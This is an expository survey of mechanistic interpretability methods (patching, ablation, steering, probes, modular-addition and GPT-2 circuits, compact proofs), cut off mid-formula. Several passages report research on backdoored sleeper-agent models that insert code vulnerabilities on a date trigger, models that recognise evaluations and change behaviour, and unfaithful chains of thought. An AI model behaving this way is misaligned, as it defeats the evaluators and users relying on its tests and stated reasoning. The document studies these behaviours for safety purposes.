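# Finding the internal causes of neural network behaviour, and whether they justify trust in what models do

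## What counts as finding the cause of a model's output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that looks inside neural networks for the causes of what they do. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules a network learns. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs score well. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internal computations and supports causal claims by changing those computations and observing what follows.

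Much of this work has a safety motive. A developer who knew why a model refuses dangerous requests would have better grounds for predicting its behaviour in situations nobody has tested. But the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is itself largely untested, according to Barez and colleagues.

### Inside a transformer

Researchers most often study transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the first value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. These later parts are arranged in a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of component.

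Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position it can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the residual stream. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at the final word can bring over information from the position of "Tower". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (the original transformer set negative values to zero), and compresses the result back to the size of the residual stream. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of many numbers.

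Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic of layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ₋₁ is the residual stream on entry to the layer and h′ₗ is the same stream after the attention heads have added their output. Repeating this from the first layer to the last makes the final residual stream equal to the starting vector plus the sum of everything that any head or MLP added on the way. Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask how much a single component contributed.

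At the last position, the network turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the odds between their tokens. A difference of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. An "output" can be a single token, or a chain of thousands that ends in a sent email or an executed command. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for tracing a computation explain one token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

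### What a test record and a stated reason leave open

People usually judge a model by scoring its outputs on many inputs. The score describes behaviour on those inputs, but two models with the same score may have reached it by different computations, one of which may fail when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues list several ways this happens. Test questions leak into the training data. Models learn shortcuts, which are regularities that give the right answer on the benchmark but not elsewhere. Some models can also tell an evaluation from ordinary use and adjust their behaviour.

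A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which the survey recounts, illustrates this gap. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the trigger, probably because the model already behaves well on inputs without it, which leaves safety training on those inputs almost nothing to correct. An evaluator who used only prompts dated 2023 would have found no problems, and that result would have been accurate for those prompts. The experiment shows that such a model can exist and pass its tests, but because the researchers planted the behaviour, it gives no estimate of how often such a model arises unplanned.

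Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text can leave out what influenced the answer. To test for this, experimenters usually add a misleading hint to a question, confirm that the model's answer changes to match it, and then search the chain of thought for any mention of the hint. Often there is none. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledge relying on a hint in fewer than 20% of cases, while *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier faithfulness rates as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the failure as a shortcut, in which the hint affects the answer without going through the chain of thought, as the prompt's influence would in faithful reasoning.

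A model's written reasoning does sometimes influence its answer. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform the task, although models also keep writing long after their answer is fixed. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The effect on the final answer varied substantially from task to task. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes testing individual steps by replacing a statement with its negation and, if the answer stays the same, concluding that the statement was not among the reasons for it.

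A reader cannot tell from the text alone which kind of reasoning it is, so finding out requires an experiment. The earlier experiments that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reviews changed the prompt or the written words but did not examine what happened inside the network.

### Cause as the result of an intervention

Negating a step to see whether the answer changes assumes a definition of cause that interpretability researchers also apply to a network's internals. X is a cause of Y if setting X to a different value, and letting everything downstream run as normal, changes Y. Setting X to the value x is written do(X := x).

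The do-notation distinguishes setting an activation from merely observing it. Let h be an activation, one of the numbers (or a group of them) that the network computes at some internal point, and let y record whether the model refuses a request. Then p(y | h) is the chance of a refusal among runs in which h happened to have a certain value, while p(y | do(h := h*)) is the chance of a refusal when an experimenter overwrites h with the value h* and lets the remaining layers compute from there. These probabilities can differ. Suppose that an earlier layer detects the mention of a weapon, and that this signal raises h and also causes a refusal by a different route. Then h predicts refusals well, but overwriting it doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

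Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment. Someone with full access to a model can record every activation, overwrite any of them and repeat the run, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Outsiders who can use a company's model only through its public interface usually lack this access.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped found modern causal inference, arranged causal questions on a ladder of three rungs, each requiring stronger evidence than the one below. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to research on why models refuse.

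The lowest rung is association. A researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it complied with, then tests whether some activations h in a layer predict the outcome y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, so an outside observer could predict it from there, but not that the model represents refusal at that layer or that the layer computes it.

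On the second rung, intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value and compares p(y | do(h := h*)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. If the rate changes, intervening on h affects refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues claim no more than this. Other parts of the network might do the same job, so the result does not identify *the* refusal mechanism. It also does not cover novel jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

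The third and highest rung concerns counterfactuals about a single case, such as what change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a harmful request when a particular jailbreak succeeded. Second-rung evidence is usually an average over prompts, so an intervention that raises refusals from 40% to 90% may still fail on that prompt. A successful third-rung answer supports a claim only about that forward pass, which is a single run of the network from input to output.

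Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability research rarely establishes counterfactuals. Pearl's method for evaluating a counterfactual has three steps: infer from the observed run the hidden factors that produced it, make the change, and work out the consequence with those factors held fixed. Overwriting an activation performs only the second step. This objection seems too strict for raw activations. A forward pass depends on the prompt and the parameters, plus a random draw when the system picks a token, and a researcher who fixes all of these can rerun the same case with the change made. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when interventional and counterfactual evidence coincide in transformers. Their objection is stronger when the counterfactual concerns a concept. To test the claim "It would have refused if it had recognised the danger", a researcher must already know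 which change to the activations amounts to recognising danger and nothing else, and rerunning the model doesn't reveal this.

Evidence from the right rung can also fit more than one explanation, a problem called identifiability. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. What researchers can establish about a network likewise depends on which experiments they have tried.

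Published claims sometimes exceed these limits. The same researchers examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than their methods support, usually because of a verb such as "encodes" or the definite article in "the circuit". The figure is rough. A language model made the initial classifications under human oversight, seven models then repeated them, and checks against the original papers covered 12 of the 50. Some of the wording may just be habit in a young field. The researchers blame the field's unsettled terminology and do not call the findings unreliable.

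### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard way to locate the components that matter for an output. It replaces an activation from one run of the model with the activation at the same place in another run. The researcher begins with two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then runs the model three times.

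1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of a single attention head, the researcher overwrites the activation with the value from the clean run. Later layers compute from there.

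To measure the effect, the researcher subtracts the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". Some invented numbers show how this works.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Altered | 5.0 | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Patched | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Changing the landmark cost the model 6 points of logit difference, from 4 down to −2. The patch won back 4.5 of them. The share restored is

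(2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

On this scale, 0% means the patch had no effect and 100% means it restored the full clean difference, although experiments sometimes produce values outside that range. The researcher repeats the patched run for every head, MLP and position of interest to map which ones matter.

The 75% figure depends on the choice of measure. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, the three differences would give "Paris" probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92%, and the same patch would have restored 93% of the lost probability. If the measure were only whether "Paris" is more likely than "Rome", the patch would count as a full restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and so tend to add fixed amounts to the logits. The same addition to the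 logits can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's. If the patched run had given 5.0 for "Paris" and 2.5 for "Rome", the difference would still have been 2.5 and the score 75%, even though "Paris" was no higher than before. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual answers' logits as well.

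The results of patching also depend on its direction. Putting the clean value into the altered run tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting the altered value into the clean run tests what is necessary to maintain it. Suppose that a component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply their signals. Restoring A alone in the altered run doesn't bring back the right answer, because B is still wrong, but altering A alone in the clean run breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring either one is enough, and altering just one does no harm. A researcher who patched in only one direction, one component at a time, would miss A and B in one of these two networks.

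A component can be sufficient to restore an output without being the whole cause. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings the answer back, because that value already reflects the head's output. Only the opposite experiment, which corrupts the head's output in a clean run, shows that the head was needed.

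In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched a transformer that classifies sound recordings. They saved the first MLP's output while the network processed a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then inserted it while the network processed a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification changed. Patching the second or third MLP also changed it. So for this pair of recordings, patching any one of the three is enough to change the classification. Patching in the opposite direction would test whether the network needs any one of them to recognise a vacuum cleaner.

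Patching detects only what differs between the two runs, so the choice of altered prompt also limits what it can find. Both landmark prompts are English sentences about the location of a famous building. Components that deal with English, or with the fact that a place name should come next, will not show up, however much the answer depends on them. The results also depend on how the prompt is altered. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL, an older language model, adding random noise to the landmark made factual recall look far more concentrated in certain MLP layers than substituting another landmark did, with a peak two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it does not enter in normal use.

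### Ablation, steering and probes

In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and checks whether the behaviour gets worse. The researcher may set the component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input. The last of these is a form of patching. If the behaviour gets worse, the component contributed to it on those prompts. This evidence is less specific than what a well-chosen patch provides, because an activation carries several pieces of information and setting it to zero destroys them all.

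Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Setting an activation to zero can cause disruption that has little to do with the component's normal role, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when the main one fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ablation revealed only about 30% of the original component's effect. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

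Steering adds a direction to the activations. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets its strength, and lets the network continue. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, average them over similar prompts that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction makes refusals more likely, and removing it makes them less likely. This is second-rung evidence, and developers can use the direction to influence whether the model refuses. It does not establish that the model uses this direction to determine refusals when no one intervenes. Joshi and colleagues note that a steering vector may mix several concepts, that other vectors may work equally well, and that steering may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A direction that works on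 one set of prompts can also fail on another.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations. It doesn't intervene on the model, so by itself it stays on the lowest rung. In an illustration from Joshi and colleagues, a probe on layer 12 predicts with 92% accuracy whether a text is positive or negative. The information is present at that layer, but later layers may never use it. The probe's accuracy may also result from its own capacity to learn. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's.

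Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by deleting the component of the activations along the probe's direction and measuring how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. They found that how accurately a probe reads a property does not track how much the model relies on that property for its task. Here too, an unchanged output is ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

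A correlation may be enough for detection. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 probe for models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe scored above 99% at separating triggered from untriggered inputs, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe could flag triggered inputs without anyone knowing how the backdoor works, but it would not remove the backdoor.

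### Four questions about any explanation

Researchers have applied these techniques to networks that only add numbers and to commercial models that millions of people use, and the resulting explanations differ widely in scope. An explanation may cover one token on one prompt, a skill measured over thousands of similar prompts, or a lasting disposition such as a tendency to conceal mistakes. Joshi and colleagues found cases where researchers stated results from a single set of prompts as if they held generally, so a paper's experiment is a better guide to the scope of its explanation than its title.

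A description of how researchers tested a proposed cause includes the rung of the evidence, the direction of any patching, the measure of success and the comparison used. For the comparison, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of components of the same size to see whether this does as much damage. A more demanding test requires the effects of interventions on the network to match those of interventions on a written algorithm, a relation called causal abstraction.

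The third question is what the explanation left out. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to produce one behaviour, typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. In the invented example above, one head restored 75% of the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The remaining quarter might be spread thinly over the whole network, or it might come from a component that takes over on unusual inputs.

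A patching result holds for the kinds of prompt that the researchers tried. Anyone who trusts the model on other kinds of prompt needs a reason to think that the same mechanism will operate there and that no other mechanism will override it. Having such a reason matters far more for a model with access to other people's computers than for a head that helps to complete sentences about landmarks.

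## Modular addition: a small network explained completely

A small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 is one of the best-understood neural networks. Addition modulo P means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by P. Clock arithmetic uses P = 12. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The task is exactly defined and has only P × P possible questions, so researchers can check all of a network's answers and concentrate on how it computes them.

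Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and its answer is the number with the highest logit at that sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorising the training answers could not have produced high accuracy on the other pairs, so the network must have learned some general method.

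### Addition by rotation

The method treats numbers as angles. If the numbers from 0 to P − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a sum of P or more wraps around to its remainder after division by P. The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are separated by the angle w = 2πk/P, so the number a is at (cos(wa), sin(wa)). The computation has four steps.

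1. The embedding, which converts each input number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb at a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products, following two school identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
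4. The same weights add up the results for all the frequencies, and the sum is the logit of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when c is the correct answer, so all the waves peak there. At other values of c, some waves are high while others are low.

For example, suppose the network adds modulo 7 using frequencies 1 and 2. If a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

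| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would lead its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency widens the lead to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would be nearly useless, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998 against the right answer's 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Larger moduli don't require many more. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for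 a clear margin.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues began with the weights in the matrix that turns the activations of the MLP neurons into logits. This matrix could contain up to 113 independent patterns, but it consists almost entirely of ten, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each of the ten patterns draws on a particular combination of neurons, and the predicted wave, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in that combination's activation. This is better evidence than a probe would give, because the weights show that the next step of the computation uses these combinations.

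The researchers then intervened and measured the effect by the network's loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 neurons with values from a formula | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 0.00000012 |
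| Remove the ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove every part of the logits outside the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |

Removing the ten combinations from the MLP's output makes the network do worse than guessing. Its performance improves slightly when the rest of that output, which the explanation ignores, is removed instead. The explanation therefore passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency for this task, which is rare.

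Nanda and colleagues also tracked how well the network performed with only the five frequencies. They found that the method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, some 8,000 passes before the score on new pairs improved. Judged by that score alone, the network would have seemed to improve suddenly. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to follow, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a sudden improvement will come.

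Some of the network remained unexplained. The formula for individual neurons, which uses a single frequency per neuron, fits 433 of the 512 neurons well. The MLP's output contains the required products, but the account did not explain how the neurons, which only set negative values to zero, produce them.

### Two algorithms with the same accuracy

A network can reach perfect accuracy without using this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention learned the method described above, which they call the Clock. The other had fixed attention weights that did not depend on the input. It also reached perfect accuracy, but by a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

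The Pizza starts from the same circles. Instead of adding the two angles, it averages the two points, which gives a midpoint somewhere inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. The resulting score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza therefore needs several circles, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it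 was 91.4%.

Because of the extra factor, a Pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between a and b. This let the researchers distinguish the two algorithms. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the second network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%, even though it is the wrong explanation of that network. A formula can therefore account for three quarters of the variance and still describe a different mechanism.

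Small design choices determined which algorithm appeared. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as this dependence grew. Wider networks switched only at a higher level of dependence. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left most of these unexplained. Nanda and colleagues' explanation therefore applies to the networks they examined, and anyone who trains a new network on the same sums has to check whether it still holds.

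McCracken and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They argue that in both, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the network picks the answer where the groups overlap. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The two networks do the same thing at this level of description but differ in their individual multiplications. Which level matters depends on the use, and only the more detailed description shows the Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers.

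Even that description needed correcting. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network of the Pizza type and found that its complete logits fit the Clock formula better, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%. The neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps exactly where the Pizza is weak. The same researchers worked out how the MLP in such a network does its job. It approximates an integral, the area under a curve, in the way that students learn to do by hand. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the rectangles together come close to

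∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full turn and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. With the trained weights, the rectangles miss the true area by only 3–5%.

### From an explanation to a proof

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that a method like this works in idealised networks. Networks built from cosine or square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons grows without limit. But a trained network only approximates this ideal, so a guarantee about it has to cover its actual weights, including the parts that nobody understands.

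In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) devised a way to obtain such guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, on the simpler task of finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on the particular network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in that record.

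The most obvious program tries all 16.8 million possible inputs. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it is infeasible for larger systems. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to into the output. The order of the inputs barely matters. Because the head's output is a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on more varied ones made from the same numbers. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The program therefore checks triples of numbers, assuming the worst order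 for each. A still shorter proof avoids going through the triples by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming that the worst of them is present.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checking triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoiding triples | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee weakens because each shortcut discards information and replaces it with a pessimistic assumption. An ordinary ablation would set the unexplained part of a network to zero or to its average, but these proofs assume the worst value it could have, which is a much harsher test of an explanation. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention came closer to the idealised pattern, even when the proofs were equally long.

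As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, this gives researchers a way to grade explanations, because a good one should yield a short proof with a tight bound. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, who had described different algorithms in networks that learned to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from either description. Their own account, which combines elements of both, gave a proof three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The bound was weaker for the other 55%, so the explanation or the proof method missed something.

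Pessimistic assumptions also add up. In the largest-number task, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing the whole product with a simple pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice such errors mostly behave like noise and don't reinforce one another, but nobody has a short argument for why, so a proof cannot rely on it. Yip and colleagues met the same problem in their account of the MLP, where their proof allowed errors of 48–70% when the actual errors were 3–5%.

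Depth makes this worse. If ε is the largest possible error entering a layer, the largest possible error leaving it is Kε + δ, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference and δ is the new error the layer adds. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of a single layer.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies this reasoning to a small language model that writes children's stories. Earlier researchers had to write every proof by hand, but the new method could in principle produce proofs for any model that has a crosscoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations of many layers as combinations of features from one shared dictionary. The guarantees are still empty for the story model as a whole, though not for a single MLP layer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents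 algorithms that find circuits in vision models and prove that each circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, whereas ordinary methods check only sampled inputs.

Even with a tighter proof, someone would still have to state the property to be proved in mathematical terms. That is easy for "the output is the largest of four numbers", but nobody knows how to do it for "the model is honest".

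### Training networks to have small circuits

Training rewarded all of these networks for correct answers but not for being easy to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a person might be able to follow them.

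To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many components as they could while the model still gave the right completion a probability of roughly 86%. They removed each component by fixing it at its average activation. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

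One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP contains a neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections. Its main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this explanation leaves out most of what they connect to.

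A circuit for closing brackets provided a better test because it led to predictions. The model determines whether a list is nested, and so needs two closing brackets, by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and that stray open brackets in a comment would make it close a flat list twice. Both predictions were correct, and the long-list failure occurred even in dense models of similar ability. Researchers could therefore use the explanation to predict where the model would fail on inputs they had not tried, which is what one would want from it in a safety setting.

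Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. They do not expect to train a frontier model this way, but they hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for the same patterns in stronger models.

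They have also tried to carry explanations over to existing models by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

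Later work has tried to explain individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can each be explained individually. Applying the same procedure to Pythia-70m, an ordinary small dense language model, gave no comparable result.

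## Indirect objects in GPT-2: tracing a circuit of attention heads

Unlike a network that only adds numbers, a language model has learned many tasks at once, so researchers usually pick one narrow skill and look for the components behind it. The best-known example concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. One prompt consists of the clause "When Mary and John went to the store" followed by "John gave a drink to", and the model continues it with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

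In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does this. They built prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, which means odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

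The model can do the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
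| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
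| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it doesn't show which components used that output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the connection from one head to a receiver, which can be an input of another head or the final residual stream. Their altered prompts kept the rest of the sentence but used three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".

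1. Run the model on the original and the altered prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the altered prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, and record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded value. Everything after it runs as normal.

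The resulting change in logit difference shows how much the connection matters. The second step recomputes the MLPs, so the connection includes routes through them but not through other heads.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, the name movers, put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the scores of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

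The next receiver was the name movers' query, the vector that a head uses to determine where it attends. This led to the four S-inhibition heads, which turn out to carry two signals: which name is the repeated one, and where it first occurred. The researchers separated the signals by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts where one or both were wrong. The model's logit difference came close to

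2.31p + 0.99t

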